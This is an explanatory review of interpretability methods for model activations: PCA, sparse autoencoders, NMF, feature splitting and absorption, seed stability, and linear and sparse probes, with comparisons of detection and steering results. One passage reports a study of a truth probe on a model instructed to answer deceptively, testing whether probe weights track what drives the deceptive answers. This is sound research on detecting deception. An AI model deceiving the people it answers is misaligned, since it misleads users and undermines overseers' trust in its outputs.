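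The researchers applied both methods to the 768 coordinates of the last MLP block's output in DINOv2 ViT-B/14, an image model. The C-Score measures how similar a unit's 100 most activating images are in the model's own activation space. For SIM@1, they chose one concept to explain each unit and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images. The win rate is how often a majority of three vision-language models judged a unit's top nine images more coherent than those of a unit from another method. R² measures how well the method rebuilds the original activations. All values are percentages.

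| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Win rate | R² | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 100 | 84.3 |
| PCA, first quarter of components | 33.0 | 14.5 | 53.9 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| PCA, first half | 27.5 | 11.3 | – | 92.9 | 83.4 |
| PCA, all components | 23.4 | 9.1 | – | 100 | 84.3 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 57.2 | 78.3 |

PCA with all its components only centres and rotates the activations, yet it scored below the original coordinates on both purity measures, mostly because of the low-variance components. The averages imply that the half of the components with the least variance had a mean C-Score of about 19 and a mean SIM@1 of about 7. The original coordinates may do better only because each one includes some of the high-variance directions. Comparing them with a random rotation, which wasn't among the baselines, would test this.

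The C-Score also favours high-variance components, because images that share one tend to have similar activation vectors. But SIM@1, which uses separate models to estimate which concepts are present, also fell when Bağcı and colleagues kept more components, so variance does seem related to interpretability in this model. It is also related to usefulness, since discarding three quarters of the components lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. However, average accuracy barely reflects directions that matter for a few rare images.

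Semi-NMF did much better on all three purity measures in the table and had the highest win rate of the 12 methods tested. But it scored lower than both PCA and the original coordinates on the average similarity of a unit's top 30 images, measured with the image model CLIP (55.9, compared with 62.8 and 59.9). It also lost 43% of the activations' variance. Its advantage was smaller in a second image model, a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, where its SIM@1 was 14.6, compared with 12.2 for PCA and 11.3 for the original coordinates.

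## The view that concepts outnumber neurons: sparse dictionaries

Unlike PCA and ICA, sparse dictionaries can have many more directions than a layer has dimensions. Researchers use them because they think language models encode concepts in superposition.

### The argument from superposition

The argument has three premises:

1. Each concept has a direction in activation space. If concept i has direction wᵢ and strength sᵢ, the activation vector is h = s₁w₁ + … + sₙwₙ.
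2. Few concepts are present in any one input, so most of the strengths are zero.
3. The number of concepts, n, is larger than the number of dimensions, m.

*Toy Models of Superposition* offers two reasons to believe that concepts correspond to directions. Arithmetic on word vectors works as expected, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" close to "queen". A concept stored along a direction is also easy for a network to use, because a neuron can pick it out in one step by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. Sparsity is plausible for text, as most passages have nothing to do with Hebrew or DNA. It is harder to check that concepts outnumber dimensions, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a trained model.

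If concepts have directions and outnumber the dimensions, no rotation can make every coordinate pure. Suppose each of the m rotated axes responded to at most one concept, meaning that at most one wᵢ had a nonzero projection onto it. Because the axes span the whole space, every concept has a nonzero projection onto at least one of them. There could then be at most m concepts, but there are more. Counting positive and negative values as separate units raises the limit to 2m. Above the limit, some coordinates must be mixed, but others may still be pure.

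*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes interference between concepts as a drawback of superposition. This interference is small if concepts occur rarely, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, the dimension of the activation space.

If 10,000 concepts have random directions in a 512-dimensional space, two of those directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. When five concepts are present at strength 1, the projection onto an absent concept's direction is typically about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates present from absent concepts almost perfectly. When 50 are present, that projection is typically about 0.3, and more than 500 absent concepts also exceed the threshold.

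Small networks respond to sparsity as the argument predicts. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a network trained to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this would generalize to real networks.

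No dictionary, or any other choice of directions, can separate concepts that produce identical activations, and training can favour neurons that mix concepts in this way. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, considered a single on-off neuron and four equally likely concepts, exactly one of which is present at a time and determines the next token. If the neuron responds to one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron even though its activation is the same for both concepts.

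### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the concepts' directions and strengths from the activation vectors alone. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it processes each vector h in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every dictionary element: f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e).
2. The decoder adds up the elements' directions in those amounts: ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

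Each column of W_d is one element's direction. The encoder bias b_e works as a threshold. If it is negative for some element, that element stays at zero until the projection is large enough to outweigh it. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the error in rebuilding h, the second is a penalty on total activation, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length of one, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions.

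Any complete set of axes can rebuild the activations perfectly, so only the penalty on total activation favours some over others. In the layer that encodes French along (1, 1)/√2 and law along (1, −1)/√2, a French text with no legal content gives h = (0.71, 0.71). Rebuilding it takes a total activation of 1.41 with the neuron axes but only 1 with the French direction. A French legal text gives h = (1.41, 0), which takes 1.41 with the neuron axes and 2 with the French and law directions. If the two concepts occur independently, each with probability p, the French and law directions have the lower average total when p is below 0.59, so the penalty favours them only if the concepts are fairly rare.

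The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly concepts are present. If one element alone accounts for a concept at strength t, the loss is lowest when the SAE assigns it a strength of t − λ/2. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active elements directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a cutoff for each element and leaves larger values unchanged. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), dictionaries typically have 16 to 128 times as many elements as the model has dimensions, and a common problem is "dead" elements that never activate.

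Older dictionary-learning algorithms search for the best sparse combination separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors and partly because it is weaker. A stronger algorithm might recover information that the network can't access. An SAE is less likely to do this because its encoder is built much like the network's MLP layers.

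### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is an alternative for activations that are never negative, such as those after a ReLU. It approximates a matrix H, whose rows are the activation vectors, by a product CD of two matrices with no negative entries. Each row of D is a direction, and each row of C gives the amount of each direction in one activation vector. A common algorithm starts with random positive values in C and D and updates the two matrices in turn. Each update multiplies every entry by a positive factor chosen to reduce the squared error, so no entry can become negative.

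Unlike PCA and ICA, NMF depends on the neuron axes, because a rotation would introduce negative numbers. It may even return those axes. Suppose French adds (2, 1) to the activations of a pair of neurons and law adds (1, 2). Those two directions reconstruct every activation vector exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), so NMF could return either pair. Using fewer components than neurons rules out the neuron axes as an exact solution, but leaves too few components for each concept in superposition to have its own. Finding more directions than dimensions requires an extra constraint, such as a sparsity penalty.

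NMF also can't represent a concept that lowers some neurons' activations, and it can't be applied to the residual stream, whose coordinates can be positive or negative. Semi-NMF, one of the baselines in *DUNE*, has neither limitation and resembles an SAE without an encoder.

### Explanation scores for five bases

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAE elements, the original axes, random directions, PCA and ICA using the same automated explanation scores. Their main comparison used the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, with a dictionary of 1,024 elements per layer. They scored 150 units from each basis. GPT-4 explained each unit from five of the 64-token fragments that activated it most, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on five other top fragments and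 five random ones.

The SAE elements scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and barely higher in the last layer. ICA was the best of the alternatives, and the residual stream's own axes did no better than random directions.

The absolute scores were modest. The first five elements in layer 1, in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the best of these as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. A mixed unit can thus score fairly well, provided its explanation mentions the mixture.

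Preliminary tests from the same project examined between 40 and 150 units per basis in one of Pythia-70M's MLP layers, which has 2,048 neurons. PCA and ICA scored no higher than the neurons, while SAE elements scored higher than neurons and random directions. The first 30 or so principal components were highly interpretable, but later ones were no better than neurons. The ICA result is weak evidence because ICA had to estimate 2,048 directions from only about 65,000 activation vectors.

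These scores are weak evidence about whether concepts outnumber dimensions. The MLP dictionary had 2,048 elements, the same as the number of neurons. Larger MLP dictionaries had so many dead elements that there were sometimes fewer live ones than neurons. Even in the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer elements than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, which is some reason to want the extra elements. But the higher explanation scores seem to come from choosing sparse directions, which an SAE could do even without superposition.

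The preliminary tests also exposed a flaw in the score. In layer 2 of the residual stream, the original axes scored as well as the SAE elements when top and random fragments were pooled, but worse on either kind alone. Activations along some axes stay high throughout a passage, such as one consisting mostly of numbers. If a unit's activation is near 10 in five such fragments and near 0 in five random ones, predicting 10 for every token in the first group and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation close to 1, even though it explains none of the variation within a fragment. When Cunningham and colleagues computed scores on random fragments only, every basis did much worse, but SAE elements still scored highest, especially in early layers.

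### Whether thresholds explain the advantage

An SAE element is active only when its projection exceeds a learned threshold. A plain projection has no threshold, so it may be positive for about half of all inputs. In the example with five of 10,000 concepts present, interference makes the projection onto an absent concept's direction positive about half the time. A threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of these false activations. SAE elements might therefore score higher because of their thresholds, even if their directions were no better.

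The project's preliminary tests checked this in the MLP layer by removing the biases from the SAE elements. The elements still scored well above neurons and random directions on the pooled fragments. Giving neurons and random directions a proportional negative bias, followed by a ReLU, raised their scores only slightly, if at all. Cunningham and colleagues later tried another version in the residual stream, keeping only the K largest PCA or ICA coordinates active for each input, where K matched the average number of active elements in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap.

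So thresholds don't account for most of the advantage in pooled scores. But they do matter on ordinary text, since without their biases the SAE elements were almost useless for predicting activations in random fragments. The baselines' thresholds were also cruder because they weren't fitted to each direction, as an SAE's are during training. An SAE with some of its parts frozen at random values is a stricter control.

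### Human ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues relied more on human judgement. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 dictionary elements on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. They mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 elements, excluding 168 that never activated and 292 that almost never did.

Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, rated 162 units without being told which were neurons and which were SAE elements. To avoid judging units only by the examples that activated them most, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals for how well they fitted a single explanation, how specific it was, and whether it also explained the tokens the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for SAE elements and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that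 Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The team considered intervals scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

The difference is so large that a second rater would probably not have reversed it. But the rater had worked on the project and might have recognised SAE elements from how they activate, and with only one rater, nobody can estimate how much raters would have disagreed.

SAE elements also did better than neurons in automated tests. Claude wrote explanations of the units and used them to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were considerably better for SAE elements. In another test, it used the explanations to judge whether a unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE elements and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. These comparisons included no basis other than neurons, so they don't show whether PCA, ICA or another set of sparse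 directions would have done as well.

Individual elements are perhaps more persuasive evidence than the averages. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens that activated one element. That share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. No neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the element's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons had weights of at least 0.1 in the element's direction.

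To check that such elements didn't simply reflect the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting elements responded to a single token, and the team couldn't find sensible explanations for most of the others.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The largest model in either had 410 million parameters, and researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Scoring methods have changed too. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that an SAE element may be active in fewer than 1 in 10,000 contexts, so a good explanation should mainly help distinguish active contexts from inactive ones. For their "detection" score, a language model uses the explanation to make this distinction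 instead of predicting exact activation values.

### Feature splitting and dictionary size

A larger SAE dictionary often replaces an element of a smaller one with several narrower elements, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their 512-element dictionary had one element for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The 4,096-element dictionary had three, for letters, for digits and for strings that encode ordinary text, and the 16,384-element dictionary had many more. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred elements that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If SAE elements were the network's own units, a larger dictionary should instead contain the elements of a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one missed.

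Bricken and colleagues argue that splitting is harmless. They conjecture that a network has a very large set of true concepts grouped in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster with one element. Chanin and colleagues also see no problem when a unit for words starting with L splits into one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l, since both are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful.

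Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only add detail. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 elements. The smallest dictionary missed some concepts altogether. Of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, where a close match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Adding such elements to the smallest SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. One of these elements responded to "make sure", and the nearest elements in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

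Even a large dictionary leaves information out. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to predicting text, and their largest preserved 94.5%. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Splitting also doesn't explain why some elements in Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries resembled several elements in a smaller one. These elements may represent combinations of concepts, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary with one element per direction represents a blue square using two elements, with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with nine elements, one for each combination of colour and shape, uses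 a single element with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its elements are less basic.

To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-element dictionary instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 elements and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke an element for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of an element's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right element from five candidates 73% of the time.

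The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so many elements are at least partly combinations of simpler ones. But the other 45% might contain information specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and suggest choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Their transcoders represented addition as a lookup table, with elements for single cases such as numbers ending in 6 plus numbers ending in 9. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a few simple transformations. The table would be accurate, and each element would encode a single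 concept, but it would obscure how the model adds.

### Feature absorption

Besides splitting concepts into narrower elements, an SAE can show absorption, where a broad element fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Chanin and colleagues traced absorption to concepts that form a hierarchy, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". If the two have perpendicular directions and strength 1, representing "short" with both elements takes a total activation of 2. An element that points halfway between them needs only 1.41 if the general S element stays off, so the SAE can reconstruct the activations just as well with a lower sparsity penalty.

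They reproduced this with four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four elements recovered all of them perfectly. When they changed the data so one concept appeared only alongside a more common one, the element for the common concept stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, and the rarer concept's element pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions. This SAE had the right number of elements, and the concepts satisfied the premises about directions and sparsity, so meeting both conditions does not guarantee a correct dictionary.

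In Gemma-2-2B, the element for "short" had about a fifth of the main S element's alignment with the "starts with S" direction but activated about five times as strongly, so the two supplied roughly the same amount of information about starting with S. Switching off the "short" element greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". This effect was no longer significant after Chanin and colleagues removed the element's component along the S direction.

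Purity scores can't detect absorption, because an element for words that start with S still responds only to such words even if it fails to respond to "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and found more in wider and sparser ones. Enlarging a dictionary to find missing concepts may therefore cause the elements for concepts it already has to miss more examples.

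Chanin and colleagues suggest two possible remedies, meta-SAEs and methods that represent hierarchies explicitly. *Tree SAE* (2026) takes the second approach and learns a hierarchy of elements instead of a flat list.

### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Bricken and colleagues took similarity between separately trained models as a sign that SAE elements are more than a convenient description. They examined four elements in detail, for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64, and found a counterpart for each in a second transformer trained from a different seed. The correlations between the paired elements' activations ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. But they had picked these elements because they were easy to analyse.

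Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 dictionary elements each on the same MLP outputs from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the elements of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted an element as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of elements were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3 8B.

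The share of elements found in only one SAE fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's elements still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. These elements had lower explanation scores on average, but some scored very well. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.87. A single run can therefore miss concepts that people would recognise.

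The amount of disagreement depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high overlap, above 90% in GPT-2, used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. They also found more overlap in SAEs that used the original activation penalty and in SAEs trained for longer. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were converging on a complete list of concepts.

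Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reply that the elements that change between runs matter less than the stable ones. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 elements, on GPT-2's residual stream and found that an element reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most elements reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable elements harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable elements because those were active less often.

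The 75% and 42% figures aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and a different model, and compared only decoder directions. Their result is good evidence that the most influential elements in this layer don't depend much on the seed. But an element can have a small average effect on prediction and still matter a great deal for a few rare inputs, and rare concepts are a large part of the reason for using big dictionaries.

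Gerasimov and colleagues also found structure in the unstable elements. A classifier trained to recognise them from their directions in one run worked about as well on another. Their individual directions changed between runs, but as a group they occupied a similar part of the space each time. That part had an effective dimension around 60% of the layer's, so some overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different SAEs often learn different bases for the same region of activation space. Within those regions, sparsity doesn't determine which directions are right, much as PCA can't distinguish between directions of equal variance.

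## Directions chosen by labels: linear probes

PCA, ICA and SAEs each produce a set of directions, which researchers then try to interpret. To train a linear probe, researchers first pick a concept and label some inputs, then look for the direction that best separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. If the direction should depend on the researcher's question, a layer doesn't need one correct basis, because different questions can call for different directions.

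Using labels to choose a direction avoids some of the trouble with dictionaries, whose elements change with the random seed and the dictionary's size. The choice of axes also doesn't matter, because rotating the activations doesn't change how accurate a linear probe can be. But a probe can't find a concept nobody has labeled, and any flaw in the labels can affect the direction it finds.

### Logistic probes and differences of means

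A logistic probe estimates the probability that an input contains the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w is the probe's direction and b sets its threshold. Training minimises the average of −log p over inputs that contain the concept and −log(1 − p) over those that don't, usually with a penalty on the length of w. Each example moves w by a multiple of (y − p)h, where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Examples that the probe already classifies confidently therefore have little effect.

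The difference-of-means direction, d = μ₊ − μ₋, is the average activation vector over inputs with the concept minus the average over inputs without it. It requires no training, and every example within a class counts equally.

The difference of means and the direction found by a logistic probe can differ when concepts are correlated. Suppose a layer encodes French and law along perpendicular directions, each at strength 0 or 1, and that 60% of the French texts in the training set are legal texts but only 20% of the others are. The difference of means is then the French direction plus 0.4 times the law direction, so an English contract looks partly French. A logistic probe can avoid this, because the French direction alone separates the two groups with the widest gap, and training without a regularization penalty tends towards that direction. The difference of means would also give the French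 direction alone if both groups had the same share of legal texts. But if all the French texts are legal and none of the others are, both methods return French plus law, and the error can't be detected from the data.

The logistic direction can also be the misleading one. Suppose French adds 1 to neuron 1, while formality, which is unrelated to French, adds the same amount n to both neurons. The activations (h₁, h₂) are then (a + n, n), where a is 1 for French texts and 0 for others. The difference of means is (1, 0), the direction along which the network encodes French. The best detector is h₁ − h₂, which cancels formality and equals a, but its direction is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues for the point that a detector's weights don't necessarily reflect the signal cleanly.

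*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a variant of the difference-of-means method that multiplies the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, giving Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). An ideal logistic probe has the same direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. This direction matches the plain difference of means if, for instance, the activations within each class vary equally in all directions.

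### Readable concepts and used concepts

A probe that works on new inputs shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label, but the network may not have a direction for the concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". The sum of the two projections is 2 for a red triangle and at most 1 for anything else. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 therefore detects red triangles perfectly, although the model may never treat them as a category.

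The choice of negative examples also limits what a probe can show. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a dataset of politicians' names and other people's names can't show whether a probe detects "is a politician" or "is about politics". If the negatives are random words instead, the probe might only detect that a word is somebody's name.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE elements once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each element. Only 12 elements were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing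 16 elements that ranked highly on both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for elements that ranked highly only on alignment and 1% for random elements.

This is fairly good evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what affects the output, but the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues tested statements they hadn't used for the rankings. Alignment also ignores how active an element is. When they chose elements by both alignment and activity, removing 16 elements changed 17.6% of the answers, so the probe did contain useful information about the model's behaviour.

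### Arbitrary labels and control tasks

With enough dimensions and few enough examples, a probe can fit labels that mean nothing. Take three texts with activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and toss a coin for each, getting +1, −1 and +1. The weights w = (1, −1, 0) give exactly these scores:

- 2·1 + 1·(−1) + 0·0 = 1
- 0·1 + 1·(−1) + 1·0 = −1
- 1·1 + 0·(−1) + 1·0 = 1

Any other result of the coin tosses would also have a solution, because three independent equations in three unknowns always have one. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a probe with a threshold can fit every possible labelling of 769 examples in general position, and half of all possible labellings of 1,538 such examples.

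Testing the probe on new texts exposes this kind of overfitting, because the coin toss for a fourth text is unrelated to w. But the same test can miss another kind of memorisation. If the task is to label words as nouns or verbs, a probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb and label it correctly in most new sentences, without using any information about grammar from the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure in two steps:

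1. Assign each distinct word a random label, such as "noun" for every occurrence of "walk".
2. Relabel the whole dataset accordingly, and train the same kind of probe on it.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95% on real grammar and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence about what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks used as probes with similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

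Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. The ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so accuracy on it and accuracy on the real task come from quite different problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. That seems too strong, because a probe trained to detect French could have high selectivity but detect legal text instead, if most French texts in the dataset are legal.

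A better control targets the specific shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer. Patching in earlier states recovered it more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper's control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. Performance was measured in AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average margin was about 0.28 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen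 model.

### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe works equally well in a basis and a rotated version of it, so its accuracy can't be used to compare them. A sparse probe uses at most k coordinates, so its accuracy can depend on the basis. If a layer with two neurons encodes French along (1, 1)/√2 and law along (1, −1)/√2, a probe for French needs both neurons, but only one coordinate after a 45-degree rotation. The smallest k that gives good accuracy therefore measures how concentrated a concept is in a particular basis.

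Trying every set of k neurons is impractical for large layers, so researchers usually rank neurons first, for example by the difference between their average activations with and without the concept. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ranking methods for over 100 concepts on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the choice of method hardly mattered. In the best layer for each concept, a single selected neuron had an average F1 of about 0.83, and eight reached about 0.90. Eight random neurons reached 0.76. This means that many neurons carry some information about any given concept.

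The models are small and old, but the study is still one of the clearest tests of neuron axes in language models. It used MLP activations just after the nonlinearity, where theory predicts a privileged basis. Some neurons seemed specific to a context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Setting one French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

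Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different when apart. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it and 8,000 ending in a pair of words that shared only one word with it. Many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons activated for many different unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, which is expected if the layer encodes phrases in superposition.

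They also used this task to compare neurons with random directions in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. They multiplied the activations by a random Gaussian matrix, so that each new coordinate mixed all the neurons in the layer, and repeated this with five matrices. In each basis, they took the 100 coordinates with the largest difference in means, trained a one-coordinate probe on each, and compared the 50 best probes. Probes on neurons had higher F1 scores than probes on the random mixtures. For most compounds, between one and five neurons stood out. Probes that used several coordinates also generally had lower loss in the neuron basis.

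This result supports the view that neuron axes are special in early MLP layers, without relying on anyone's impression of the top examples. But random mixtures are an easy baseline to beat, as they were in *Network Dissection*, and the comparison didn't include PCA, ICA or a sparse dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues think the task understates the neurons' advantage, because it only requires distinguishing a compound from phrases that share a word with it.

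A concept can also need many coordinates even in a good basis. For example, "athlete" might need five neurons because the model has a separate, pure neuron for each of five sports. Conversely, a one-neuron probe can score well on an impure neuron. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

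### Probes and SAE elements on 113 datasets

If SAE elements correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead than one built from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and judging grammar. They used the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They trained each SAE probe with logistic regression on the 16 or 128 elements whose average activation differed most between the classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

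Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task using validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes, and compared the test scores. They didn't use the test results to pick the best of many SAE probes, since that would have made SAEs look better than they were. With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes made average performance slightly worse. They saw no meaningful improvement with as few as two examples or with very unbalanced classes. When they flipped some labels at random, plain logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe.

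SAE probes also tended to do worse on inputs unlike the training data. One element detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French translations of them, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

The size of the gap depends on the baseline. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method read only the last token. They won on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could combine activations from the whole text, and on 8.7% when the baselines could too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that a study more favourable to SAE classifiers had used last-token baselines. They caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement, since the studies differed in other ways.

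One result that favoured SAEs came from a well-known grammar dataset in which three language models judged about a quarter of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE element for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did. The logistic probe had presumably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which is a weakness of using labels to choose the direction. Over all sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate.

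### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well directions detect a concept in text and how well they steer a model towards it. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, it used 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE elements. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them written by GPT-4o mini to include the concept. The detection test included hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

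To steer the model, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept, one for relevance to the instruction and one for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
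|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE element, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE element, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

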